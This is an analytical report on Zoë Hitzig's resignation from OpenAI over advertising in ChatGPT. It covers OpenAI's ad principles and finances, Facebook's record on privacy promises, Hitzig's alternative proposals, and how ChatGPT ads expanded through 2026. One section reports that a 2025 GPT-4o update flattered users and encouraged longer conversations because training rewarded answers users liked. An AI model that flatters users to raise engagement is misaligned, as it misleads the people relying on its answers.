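# Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT

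## The resignation and OpenAI's advertising plan

Zoë Hitzig is an economist who worked for two years as a researcher at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. She resigned on Monday 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in a guest essay in The New York Times two days later. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's published rules, but she worried that the income from them would push OpenAI to break those rules later.

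On Friday 16 January, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States. Over the weekend of 7 and 8 February, its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran a Super Bowl commercial with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them." The test began on Monday 9 February, and Hitzig left the same day. The Times published her essay on Wednesday 11 February as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.", the headline that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) cited that evening. The Times also ran it as "I Left My Job at OpenAI. Putting Ads on ChatGPT Was the Last Straw."

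### Hitzig's work before the essay

Hitzig told Times readers that she had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models and had guided its early safety policies. Because she had worked on pricing, she knew the commercial problem that advertising was supposed to solve. She was also a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows, which supports early-career scholars.

Her academic work includes mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. A good example is a proposal she wrote at Harvard with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the economist Glen Weyl. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, took up an old problem: a park or a piece of free software benefits people who paid nothing for it, so everyone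 is inclined to give too little. Under their rule a philanthropist or government tops up private donations by a formula. If the donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

For the same total in donations, a project receives much more from the fund if it has many small donors than if it has a few large ones. If 100 people give $1 each, the fund adds $9,900, bringing the total to $10,000, but it adds nothing to a single $100 donation.

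The squares and roots are meant to lead self-interested donors to fund the right amount of a public good. If S is the sum of the square roots, one more dollar from donor i raises the project's money by S/√cᵢ, so a donor keeps giving until the personal value of the project's last dollar has fallen to √cᵢ/S. Across all donors, these values add up to exactly 1, so the group as a whole values the last dollar spent at one dollar, which is the textbook condition for the right amount. The formula is vulnerable to cheating, since a donor who splits $100 among a hundred false names collects the full $10,000. Buterin and his co-authors discussed variations that limit the cost and help guard against collusion.

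Some weeks before she resigned, Hitzig recorded an interview with the podcast The Intelligence Horizon. According to the notes for the episode, *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here's What She Told Us Weeks Before*, she discussed where the incentives of companies and users can diverge, why AI companies need strong governance, why access matters as the models grow, and the surprisingly large share of ChatGPT questions that are medical or everyday "how-to" requests. The hosts wrote the notes after the essay had put her in the news, which may have affected what they emphasized. Still, the interview suggests that before she quit, she already had in mind both that people should be able to use these tools and that the company providing them has interests of its own.

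### The plan as announced and as launched

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, set out the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisements would appear in the Free tier and in Go, the cheapest subscription, which cost $8 a month in the US. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), the company launched Go in India in August 2025, extended it to 170 more countries, and made it available everywhere on the day it announced the advertising plan. The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions, at $20 and $200 a month, and the business versions would stay free of advertisements.

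Simo's post also contained five commitments, under the heading "Our ads principles." Much of the later argument turns on their wording.

| Principle | What OpenAI promised on 16 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports the company's mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit all of humanity, and makes AI more accessible |
| Answer independence | Ads have no influence on ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate and clearly labeled |
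| Conversation privacy | OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads; some way of avoiding ads will always exist, including an ad-free paid tier |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and ranks user trust and experience above revenue |

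Some of these promises bind the company more than others. Mission alignment states a purpose and rules out almost nothing. Conversation privacy limits what advertisers receive, but OpenAI can still use a person's chats to choose which ads to show them. The promise about time spent concerns how the company tunes its product, which users cannot check from outside.

The test that began on 9 February covered logged-in adults in the US. OpenAI put the advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and marked them as sponsored. It showed none to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, and it kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." Free-tier users could turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, Go subscribers also had that option, but OpenAI's launch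 post offered it only to the Free tier.

In January OpenAI said it would show an ad when a sponsored product was relevant to "your current conversation." The launch post, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), listed the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and the user's past interactions with ads as factors in choosing ads. An illustration in the post added ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts it keeps about a user between chats. The plan probably hadn't changed, since OpenAI had already promised in January a switch for turning personalization off, and there would be little to turn off if only the current conversation counted. But someone who had read only the January description of the test would have expected narrower targeting.

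The "Long-term value" section of the February post also omitted OpenAI's January promise not to optimize for time spent, and described advertisements helping people discover products they would love. The post said that the test put the January principles into practice, so the omission did not withdraw the promise.

OpenAI illustrated both posts with food. In the February example, a person asks ChatGPT for help with a potluck dinner and gets planning tips. OpenAI's system compares the topic with ads that companies have submitted, and also considers the person's past chats and which ads they have clicked or hidden. If several advertisers fit, the one most relevant to the chat comes first. The person then sees a sponsored listing below the tips for an enchilada kit from a fictional shop, Heirloom Groceries, with the kit's price and cooking time. They can dismiss the ad, ask why it appeared,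 or delete the advertising data behind it. Heirloom Groceries learns how many people saw or clicked its listing but, by OpenAI's account, nothing about the person or the dinner.

Groceries are an easy case, but a request for recipes that suit a diabetic is less clear. It would presumably fall under the health exclusion, though OpenAI did not explain in either post where that exclusion begins.

### Costs and revenue at the time

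OpenAI was growing very fast, but its spending outpaced its revenue. Annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), a defense of its infrastructure spending. She reported that computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and she counted advertising among the revenue streams that would catch up with that investment, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*.

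That $20 billion is an annualized run rate, which extrapolates current revenue to a full year. OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). In November, Fortune (2025) described company documents that projected spending of roughly $22 billion for the year, or $1.69 for every dollar of sales. In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, a Bloomberg column from the week of the announcement, Olson (2026) put the cash burned in 2025 at about $8 billion and called OpenAI "in desperate need of revenue."

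*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, linked OpenAI's turn to advertising with internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. The Decoder, citing documents obtained by The Information, reported that in early 2026 OpenAI revised its expected cash burn to $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, and did not expect positive cash flow until 2030.

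OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public only in June 2026, showed a net loss of $38.5 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Most of the increase over 2024 came from a non-cash accounting charge connected with the company's former corporate structure, a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The $34 billion spending figure is more informative. It was far above the $22 billion in the November documents, although the two totals may not count the same things.

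OpenAI expected advertising to bring in "low billions" of dollars in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Even $3 billion would have covered only about an eighth of that year's forecast cash burn. The case for advertising rested on later years and on the great majority of users who paid nothing. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted later in February, put that group at 90 percent or more. In Evans's view, advertising was meant both to cover the cost of serving these users and to let OpenAI give them its most expensive models, in the hope that they would use ChatGPT more. If Evans was right, engagement (how often and how long people use a product) was part of the business case from the start, which is in tension with a promise not to optimize for time spent.

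OpenAI also faced other pressures to introduce advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to a possible stock market listing. In December Altman had declared a "code red" over competition, chiefly from Google, and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app.

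### Altman's change of position

Altman said through much of 2024 that he disliked advertising. At Harvard he called it a "last resort" as a business model and described combining ads with AI as "uniquely unsettling." Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, but he probably spoke on 1 May at Harvard's Memorial Church, an appearance that Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* covered. He admitted to a "personal bias" against ads and argued that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. That December an OpenAI representative said the company had no current plans for advertising, according to Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024).

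By March 2025, Altman was hedging. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the business analyst Ben Thompson told him that a consumer product with billions of users means advertising. Thompson argued that advertisers would cover the cost of users unwilling to pay, and that ChatGPT could target ads extraordinarily well because users type so much into it. "I hope not," Altman replied, adding that he was "not opposed." He said, "I kind of just don't like ads that much," and preferred subscriptions, or perhaps a fee of around 2 percent when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool, as long as nobody could pay for better placement.

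Altman's tone softened over the following months. On OpenAI's podcast in mid-2025, he said he was "not totally against" an advertising product and liked the ads on Instagram, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*. He went further in October, telling Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, "I love Instagram ads." He said they had shown him things he would never have found and had made him think that "maybe ads don't always suck," whereas other internet advertising had seemed "sort of like a tax." He had no advertising model to announce yet. Thompson also asked who would pay for infrastructure deals that the Financial Times had valued at about a trillion dollars, and Altman answered, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it."

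Three months later OpenAI announced the test. Altman wrote on X that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay" (Tom's Guide, *'People want to use a lot of AI'*).

His view that advertisers should not influence ChatGPT's answers had barely changed. In 2024 he liked that users knew advertisers had not influenced their answers, and in October 2025 he argued that OpenAI's own interest would keep things that way, because trust in ChatGPT "would fall precipitously" if it ever gave less than its best answer. Answer independence put that position into writing. But at Harvard he had raised a broader objection, that advertising pulls a company's interests away from those of its users. Hitzig resigned over a similar objection.

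## Hitzig's argument, the Facebook precedent and her alternatives

In her New York Times essay, Hitzig did not object to advertising itself, writing that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be "a critical source of revenue." She worried that advertising based on users' conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. For years, users had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda." She doubted that OpenAI's ads principles would prevent such manipulation for long, because the advertising business would give the company strong incentives to override them. As evidence, she cited Facebook's history and reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase its daily users.

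She didn't think a ban on ads would solve the problem. Anthropic could promise to keep ads out of Claude, she wrote, because Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and a completely different revenue strategy. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. Without another source of revenue, the best tools would go to people who could pay that much.

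### How much people confide in ChatGPT

Hitzig knew the data on this better than most critics, because she had helped produce it. She is a co-author of the study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used a language model to sort a random sample of messages by topic, so that no person had to read them. Only 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. A summary from United Nations University cites that figure to dismiss the idea of AI as "our therapist and companion" as a myth. But 1.9 percent of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of messages. Users sent 18 billion a week in July 2025, which gives

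0.019 × 18 billion ≈ 342 million messages a week

The estimate is rough because the 1.9 percent comes from messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. It averages about one message per person every two weeks across 700 million weekly users.

The topic count also leaves out much of what Hitzig listed, because questions about symptoms or prayer fall under other headings. The study's broader category, "expressing," covers messages that neither ask for information nor assign a task. OpenAI put this category at 11 percent of use, but it includes small talk as well as confessions.

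A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), gives a better idea of when users confide in ChatGPT. It draws on the full chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the two researchers read 400 conversations that a classifier had marked as expressive. Hardly any consisted of emotion alone, and people mostly disclosed things to get a better answer. One person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India.

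By the end of the period, in early 2026, about a fifth of conversations in each country were expressive. Individual users' expressive share also rose, by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The volunteers were online gig workers willing to hand over their histories, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar shift. Its participants mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, and increasingly as a companion.

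So Hitzig was right that the record is large and intimate. Her explanation for it has less support, because these studies measured what people told ChatGPT, not why they trusted it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* cites a Forrester survey in which 83 percent of respondents said they would keep using the free version with ads. That suggests most users would put up with advertising, but they might still tell ChatGPT less.

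The step from intimate data to manipulation is harder to assess. OpenAI's Fidji Simo said in an interview that the model would not know an ad was there unless the user asked about it. If so, ChatGPT would not be steering anyone toward a product. The remaining risk is in which ad appears and when. For example, someone might spend weeks telling ChatGPT that he is failing at his job, then see an ad for an expensive training course on the evening he sounds most discouraged. This could be manipulative even if everything in the answer and the ad were true. Hitzig gave no evidence that this kind of targeting works unusually well. She argued that we lack the tools to find out, which is a reason for caution but gives little indication of how much harm to expect.

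### What happened at Facebook

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site, according to *A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos. After users protested, Facebook backed down and offered them a say in future changes. A proposal that drew 7,000 comments would go to a vote, and the result would be binding if 30 percent of active users took part.

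Turnout in Facebook's user votes never reached half a percent. Just before the first vote closed in April 2009, it stood at 0.32 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook waived its 30 percent threshold and accepted the result, which favored its proposal. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook also said it would lower the threshold, but it had not changed by 2012. That June, 87 percent of voters rejected a new data policy, and Facebook adopted it anyway. In December it asked users to approve a package that would abolish the votes and let Facebook combine their Instagram data with their profiles. A binding result needed more than 300 million voters, but only 668,872 took part, of whom 589,141 wanted to keep the old policies. Schrage (2012) announced the count and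 the company's decision to go ahead in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

Hitzig is right that Facebook promised users votes and then eliminated them, but her word "eroded" makes the commitment sound stronger than it was. Facebook had set a threshold that users were very unlikely to reach, and some complained that the notice of the last vote had gone to their spam folders. Such a promise commits a company to very little, and OpenAI's principles are worth checking for the same weakness.

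Her other example concerns privacy settings. In December 2009 Facebook showed users a series of screens announcing changes "to give you more control of your information." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012) that the changes made friend lists, profile pictures and other details public and overrode people's earlier choices. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their information, and they lost that protection for the newly public details. Hitzig wrote that the commission "found" this, but Facebook settled the case. When the FTC (2011) announced the settlement, it explained that a complaint "is not a finding or ruling" and that a settlement is not an admission.

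Another charge in the same complaint is closer to OpenAI's situation. In April 2010 Facebook told users that it never gave advertisers "any names or other information" about the people who clicked on ads. According to the FTC, from September 2008 to May 2010 the site often passed the advertiser the ID number of a user who clicked, which the advertiser could use to look up the person's real name. Facebook broke this promise without changing its policy. OpenAI's commitment to keep conversations private from advertisers is similar because it also concerns data flows that users cannot see.

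None of this shows that advertising was the cause. The commission gave no motive for the December 2009 changes. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, published in June 2012, Schrage listed Facebook's reasons for reconsidering the votes. They are self-serving but not absurd: the company had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million, it had gone public, and regulators now supervised it.

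The legal scholar and former advertising executive Dina Srinivasan offers a different explanation in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019). Facebook tried in 2007 and again in 2010 to drop its promise not to track people around the web, she writes, but failed both times because users still had other networks to go to. It succeeded only after its public offering, when it had more than a billion users and its competitors had left the market. On this account, the advertising incentive Hitzig describes was real but not sufficient, because Facebook could act on it only after losing its competition. Srinivasan's account explains the timing better, since Facebook was selling ads throughout. It is also more reassuring about OpenAI, at least while people can easily move to Gemini or Claude.

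### Daily users before there were ads

Competition can also push a company in the wrong direction, as it seems to have done at OpenAI in 2025. Hitzig wrote that OpenAI reportedly "already optimises for daily active users," probably by making the model more flattering. Her source was probably *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

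In April 2025 OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users who got the version known internally as HH preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too flattering and too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, then withdrew it within days when users complained about the flattery. Its staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

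The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that such signals came from ChatGPT showing people two responses, millions of times a day, and recording which they preferred. Someone who worked on the model told the Journal that the effect on daily users was "like a 'wow' bump." In August OpenAI switched to a less flattering model, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and pointed staff to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

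So OpenAI did pursue daily users, and at least once it chose a version of ChatGPT that brought them back despite its own staff's doubts. It is less clear whether OpenAI meant to make ChatGPT flattering. Its engineers seem to have rewarded answers people liked and got flattery as a by-product. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The pursuit of daily users was also not the "erosion of OpenAI's own principles" that Hitzig suspected, because OpenAI published its ads principles months later and they rule out optimizing for time spent, which is a different measure.

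An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon called the engagement argument circular. That seems right as a criticism of this piece of evidence, because if OpenAI pursued daily users when it had no ads, that can't show what ads do to a company. But ads do change the incentives. A Plus subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month or a thousand, and every message uses OpenAI's computing power. When a user sees ads, each extra message also gives OpenAI another chance to sell something. A company that had already put getting users to return daily ahead of its staff's warnings would have one more reason to do so again. This argument doesn't depend on what happened in 2025, so I don't think Roon's objection applies to it.

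Simo, who had helped build Facebook's advertising business, responded to the Facebook comparison a few days before the essay appeared, in the interview published by Heath (2026), *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*. She said ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's and would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever." Google's search ads respond to what people are already looking for, so Google earns its money when someone types "running shoes" and clicks on a shop, even though they then leave. A social network earns more the longer people scroll, so it has a stronger reason to keep them there.

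The difference is real, but OpenAI's launch post already allowed it to choose ads based on a user's past chats, not just what the user is looking for at that moment. Altman had said he loved Instagram's ads. Google's search ads have also become more intrusive over the years, as The Decoder pointed out in its report on the resignation. Simo may well have described the first version of ChatGPT's ads correctly, but Hitzig's doubts were about later versions.

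### Charging businesses more

Hitzig's first alternative is a cross-subsidy. A company that uses AI at scale to do valuable work that employees once did, such as writing listings for a real-estate platform, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. She compared this to the US Universal Service Fund. The Federal Communications Commission requires telecom carriers to pay a percentage of certain revenues into the fund, and they usually pass the cost on to customers. The money supports phone and broadband service in rural areas and for low-income households, and connections for schools, libraries and rural clinics.

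Roon's objection that the broadband fund does not work is too sweeping, since the fund has paid for rural networks and school connections for more than 25 years. Its serious weakness is that it draws on a shrinking pool of traditional phone revenue while broadband revenue is exempt, which is largely why the contribution rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 30 percent by 2024. A surcharge on AI would face the same problem if customers moved to products it didn't cover.

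As a rough guide to scale, expected ad income at the time of the essay was $3 billion, compared with OpenAI's annualized run rate of $20 billion.

$3 billion ÷ $20 billion = 15 percent

That spreads the surcharge over all revenue, including consumer subscriptions. If business customers supplied half of that revenue (an assumed figure), a surcharge on them alone would have to be 30 percent. The rate would be lower if business revenue grew faster, and higher if the ad income to be replaced did.

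The calculation also assumes that no customers leave. If a 30 percent higher price led businesses to cut their use by 23 percent, OpenAI's revenue would stay about the same, and it would gain only what it saved on computing. Customers could switch to Anthropic or Google, or run an open-weight model themselves. Telecom carriers can't undercut one another by refusing to contribute, because the law binds them all, so the surcharge probably needs a law that covers the whole AI industry.

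It would also be hard to decide which firms owe the charge. A firm that pays more if its AI replaced employees has an incentive to deny that it did, and OpenAI can't easily check. Hitzig used to work on mechanism design problems of this kind, but she didn't say how she would solve this one. A flat charge on heavy business use would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on firms that had replaced no one.

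### A board with binding powers

Her second proposal accepts advertising but gives some decisions about it to a board of independent experts and users' representatives. The board would make binding decisions on which conversational data OpenAI may use for targeting, what counts as a material change of policy and what the company tells users.

Hitzig cites German co-determination as one precedent. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders can still outvote them, because the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote to break ties. The system shows that a law can put people other than investors on the board of a private company. It doesn't guarantee good conduct toward outsiders. Volkswagen had worker representatives on its board while it was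 cheating on diesel emissions tests.

Workers also have unions and a shared workplace that help them choose and instruct their representatives. ChatGPT's users have nothing comparable, and Facebook's turnout suggests that few of them might vote in an election. OpenAI could instead pick user representatives at random, as courts pick jurors, though Hitzig did not say how she would choose them.

She also cited Meta's Oversight Board, whose outside experts review decisions to remove or keep posts, acknowledging that critics doubt its efficacy. Gizmodo was harsher, writing that Meta had "routinely ignored and flouted" the board, but it gave no examples. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations on wider policy are only advisory. Hitzig's board would need binding power over both policy and a source of income, which is much more than Meta gave its board.

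Facebook's 2011 settlement with the FTC is a closer precedent. It required the company to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo independent audits every two years for 20 years, according to the FTC's announcement. These binding rules and outside oversight didn't ensure compliance. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. But the FTC could impose that penalty only because the order existed. No such order backs OpenAI's principles, although the FTC can still bring a deception case against a company that breaks its public promises.

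### A data cooperative

The third alternative would put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data. Members store their records on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use them. They also set the cooperative's policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

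MIDATA shows that such a body can be set up and run, but its job is easier. Its members chose to join, and a medical study can wait for their consent. An advertising system picks an ad in the time it takes ChatGPT to answer, so nobody could approve each use. OpenAI also needs the conversations on its own computers to provide the service, whereas a medical researcher needs only what members agree to share. Transferring legal control of the data would not by itself stop OpenAI from using what it can already read.

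Users want privacy, but most of them also want ChatGPT for free. A trustee with a duty to all of them might reasonably agree to some targeting in exchange for a better free version, and would then have to set limits on it. It could set standing rules, such as a ban on ads that draw on conversations about illness, and send auditors to check that OpenAI follows them. The cooperative would then be doing much the same work as Hitzig's board and would need the same legal power over OpenAI.

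## How ChatGPT's advertising changed by December 2026

Hitzig's forecast concerned what would happen after the first advertisements. By late October 2026, OpenAI had changed who sees ads, where they appear, how it targets them and what advertisers pay for. None of these changes clearly broke any of OpenAI's five ads principles, but the company relaxed several of its launch rules and expanded its advertising in ways that the loosely worded principles do not prohibit.

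### Revenue and reach

In late March, about six weeks after the launch, ChatGPT's ads had an annualized revenue run rate of $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). The Keyword (2026) reported that only large advertisers could take part at that stage, because OpenAI required a commitment of at least $200,000. On 31 August, OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

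That was fast growth, but well short of the plan. In April OpenAI said it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* adds a goal of $100 billion by 2030. Suppose the run rate kept growing as it had between March and August, by about 56 percent a month. Revenue for the year would then be roughly

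$0.2 billion (to August) + $0.9 billion (September to December) = $1.1 billion

That is less than half the target, and by Hitzig's argument, pressure on the rules would be greatest during a shortfall. But $1 billion was only a twentieth of the total run rate OpenAI had reached in 2025, so the company could still afford to turn advertisers away.

On 21 October, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the new total at 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put it at 83. OpenAI's figure is almost certainly right, because The Information's article also gave a total of 63 for September, and adding 26 makes 89.

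The Information also put the number of current advertisers at over 100,000, five times its figure for late August. OpenAI had said that over 100,000 had run campaigns since the launch, which includes any who had since stopped, so the number active in October was probably lower. Demand for ad space was still below supply. OpenAI signed deals with two advertising-software companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

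### Launch rules and current practice

The table compares the rules in February with those on OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of late October. The first five rows are the ads principles, and the last three are rules OpenAI set for the launch.

| Subject | February 2026 | Late October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Ads support free and cheap access | The same | Too general to test |
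| Answer independence | One advertiser's listing, below the answer | Also ads during image generation, and tests of shared listings and sponsored agents | Wording kept, practice wider |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers receive total views and clicks | They also receive total conversions and can upload customer lists | Wording kept, practice wider |
| Choice and control | Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages | They also lose tools such as image generation | Wording kept, terms worse |
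| Long-term value | No optimizing for time spent (promised in January) | The same promise | Outsiders cannot check |
| Audience | Logged-in adults in the US | Also logged-out users, and 89 countries | Launch rule relaxed |
| Sensitive topics | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | No ads near "sensitive topics"; some health and finance firms may advertise | Launch rule relaxed |
| Choice among ads | The most relevant ad comes first | Relevance, bids and expected outcomes all count | Launch rule relaxed |

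The change on sensitive topics best fits Hitzig's forecast. By October, OpenAI had dropped the word "regulated" from its rule on these topics and narrowed "health" to "personal health." *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported the opening of ChatGPT ads to health and finance advertisers on 12 August and counted four rule changes since March. Political advertising remained banned.

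*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists WeightWatchers among the companies whose results OpenAI publicized in October. If someone asks how to lose ten pounds before a wedding, OpenAI could classify the question as ordinary consumer advice or as personal health, and that classification determines whether a diet company's ad may follow. OpenAI had warned in February that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature," so it never presented the original rule as permanent, but it narrowed a published protection after only six months.

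Ads for logged-out users are a weaker example, because OpenAI planned them from the start. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported in launch week that they would come in the next round of testing. By May, US advertisers could reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*. OpenAI's rule against showing ads to minors applies only to accounts, so a 14-year-old who never signs in can see ads without OpenAI breaking the rule. OpenAI addresses this by making ads for logged-out visitors suitable for all ages.

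### New places for ads

In June OpenAI began testing listings shared by several advertisers, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. In October it introduced a visual format, which it announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). While ChatGPT generates a picture, the user may see several images from one advertiser, which disappear when the picture is ready. OpenAI labels these ads and keeps them separate from the picture, so they comply with answer independence.

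Sponsored agents put more strain on the principle of answer independence. OpenAI announced a test of them in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, a person can chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The advertiser sees only the messages the person sends to its agent. Answer independence covers only what ChatGPT says, so it doesn't apply to the agent's replies. But a person who has just had impartial advice from ChatGPT about mattresses may extend some of their trust in it to a similar-looking chat with a mattress company's agent.

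### Customer lists and conversion tracking

The biggest change in targeting was custom audiences, which let an advertiser upload a list of people it wants to reach. OpenAI published terms for these lists around 17 June, according to Digital Applied's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and was promoting them to advertisers by the end of August. The news site 404 Media then tested the system by running its own ads. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), 404 Media found that advertisers could upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI checks against its users.

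404 Media reported that a list needs more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can target ads at the people on it, and that a shorter list can only be used to exclude them. OpenAI's spokesperson described a stricter rule, requiring at least 25,000 matched users, and said the company usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours and does not show advertisers who matched. An advertiser trying to reach 200 particular people could meet the first requirement by padding the list with invented addresses, but those addresses would not count toward the second because they would not match any users.

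The threshold is one of the "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" that OpenAI promised in February. It works only if OpenAI also applies it to the audience left after exclusions. Otherwise an advertiser could include 25,200 people, exclude 25,000 of them, and target the remaining 200.

Conversation privacy limits only what OpenAI gives advertisers, so it doesn't stop advertisers from sending OpenAI their customer lists. Advertisers can also send data through conversion tracking. A pixel, a small piece of code on the advertiser's website, sends OpenAI a report when someone who responded to an ad buys something or signs up. The Conversions API sends similar reports from the advertiser's own systems. OpenAI had launched both by early May, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Advertisers get only totals, but OpenAI now learns some of what people do after they leave ChatGPT.

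A click can also hint at what a person was discussing, which OpenAI's reports leave out. If a recruitment firm aims an ad at conversations about quitting a job, OpenAI never shows the firm a conversation, but anyone who clicks and then fills in the firm's application form gives it their name and a strong hint that they were talking about quitting. Facebook's ads exposed people more directly, by passing on their ID numbers. ChatGPT users have to identify themselves, though they may not realize that they are also giving away the likely topic of their conversation.

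In February, OpenAI could already use past chats and memory to personalize ads. It now describes the data it uses as "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience," which is vaguer and could cover more. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ads were based on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. That matches the rule for people who turn personalization off, and for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads. Elsewhere, OpenAI can still use both past chats and memory, according to its help page. The page also says that turning personalization off stops OpenAI from using other chats, ad history and topics, but it doesn't mention advertisers' customer lists.

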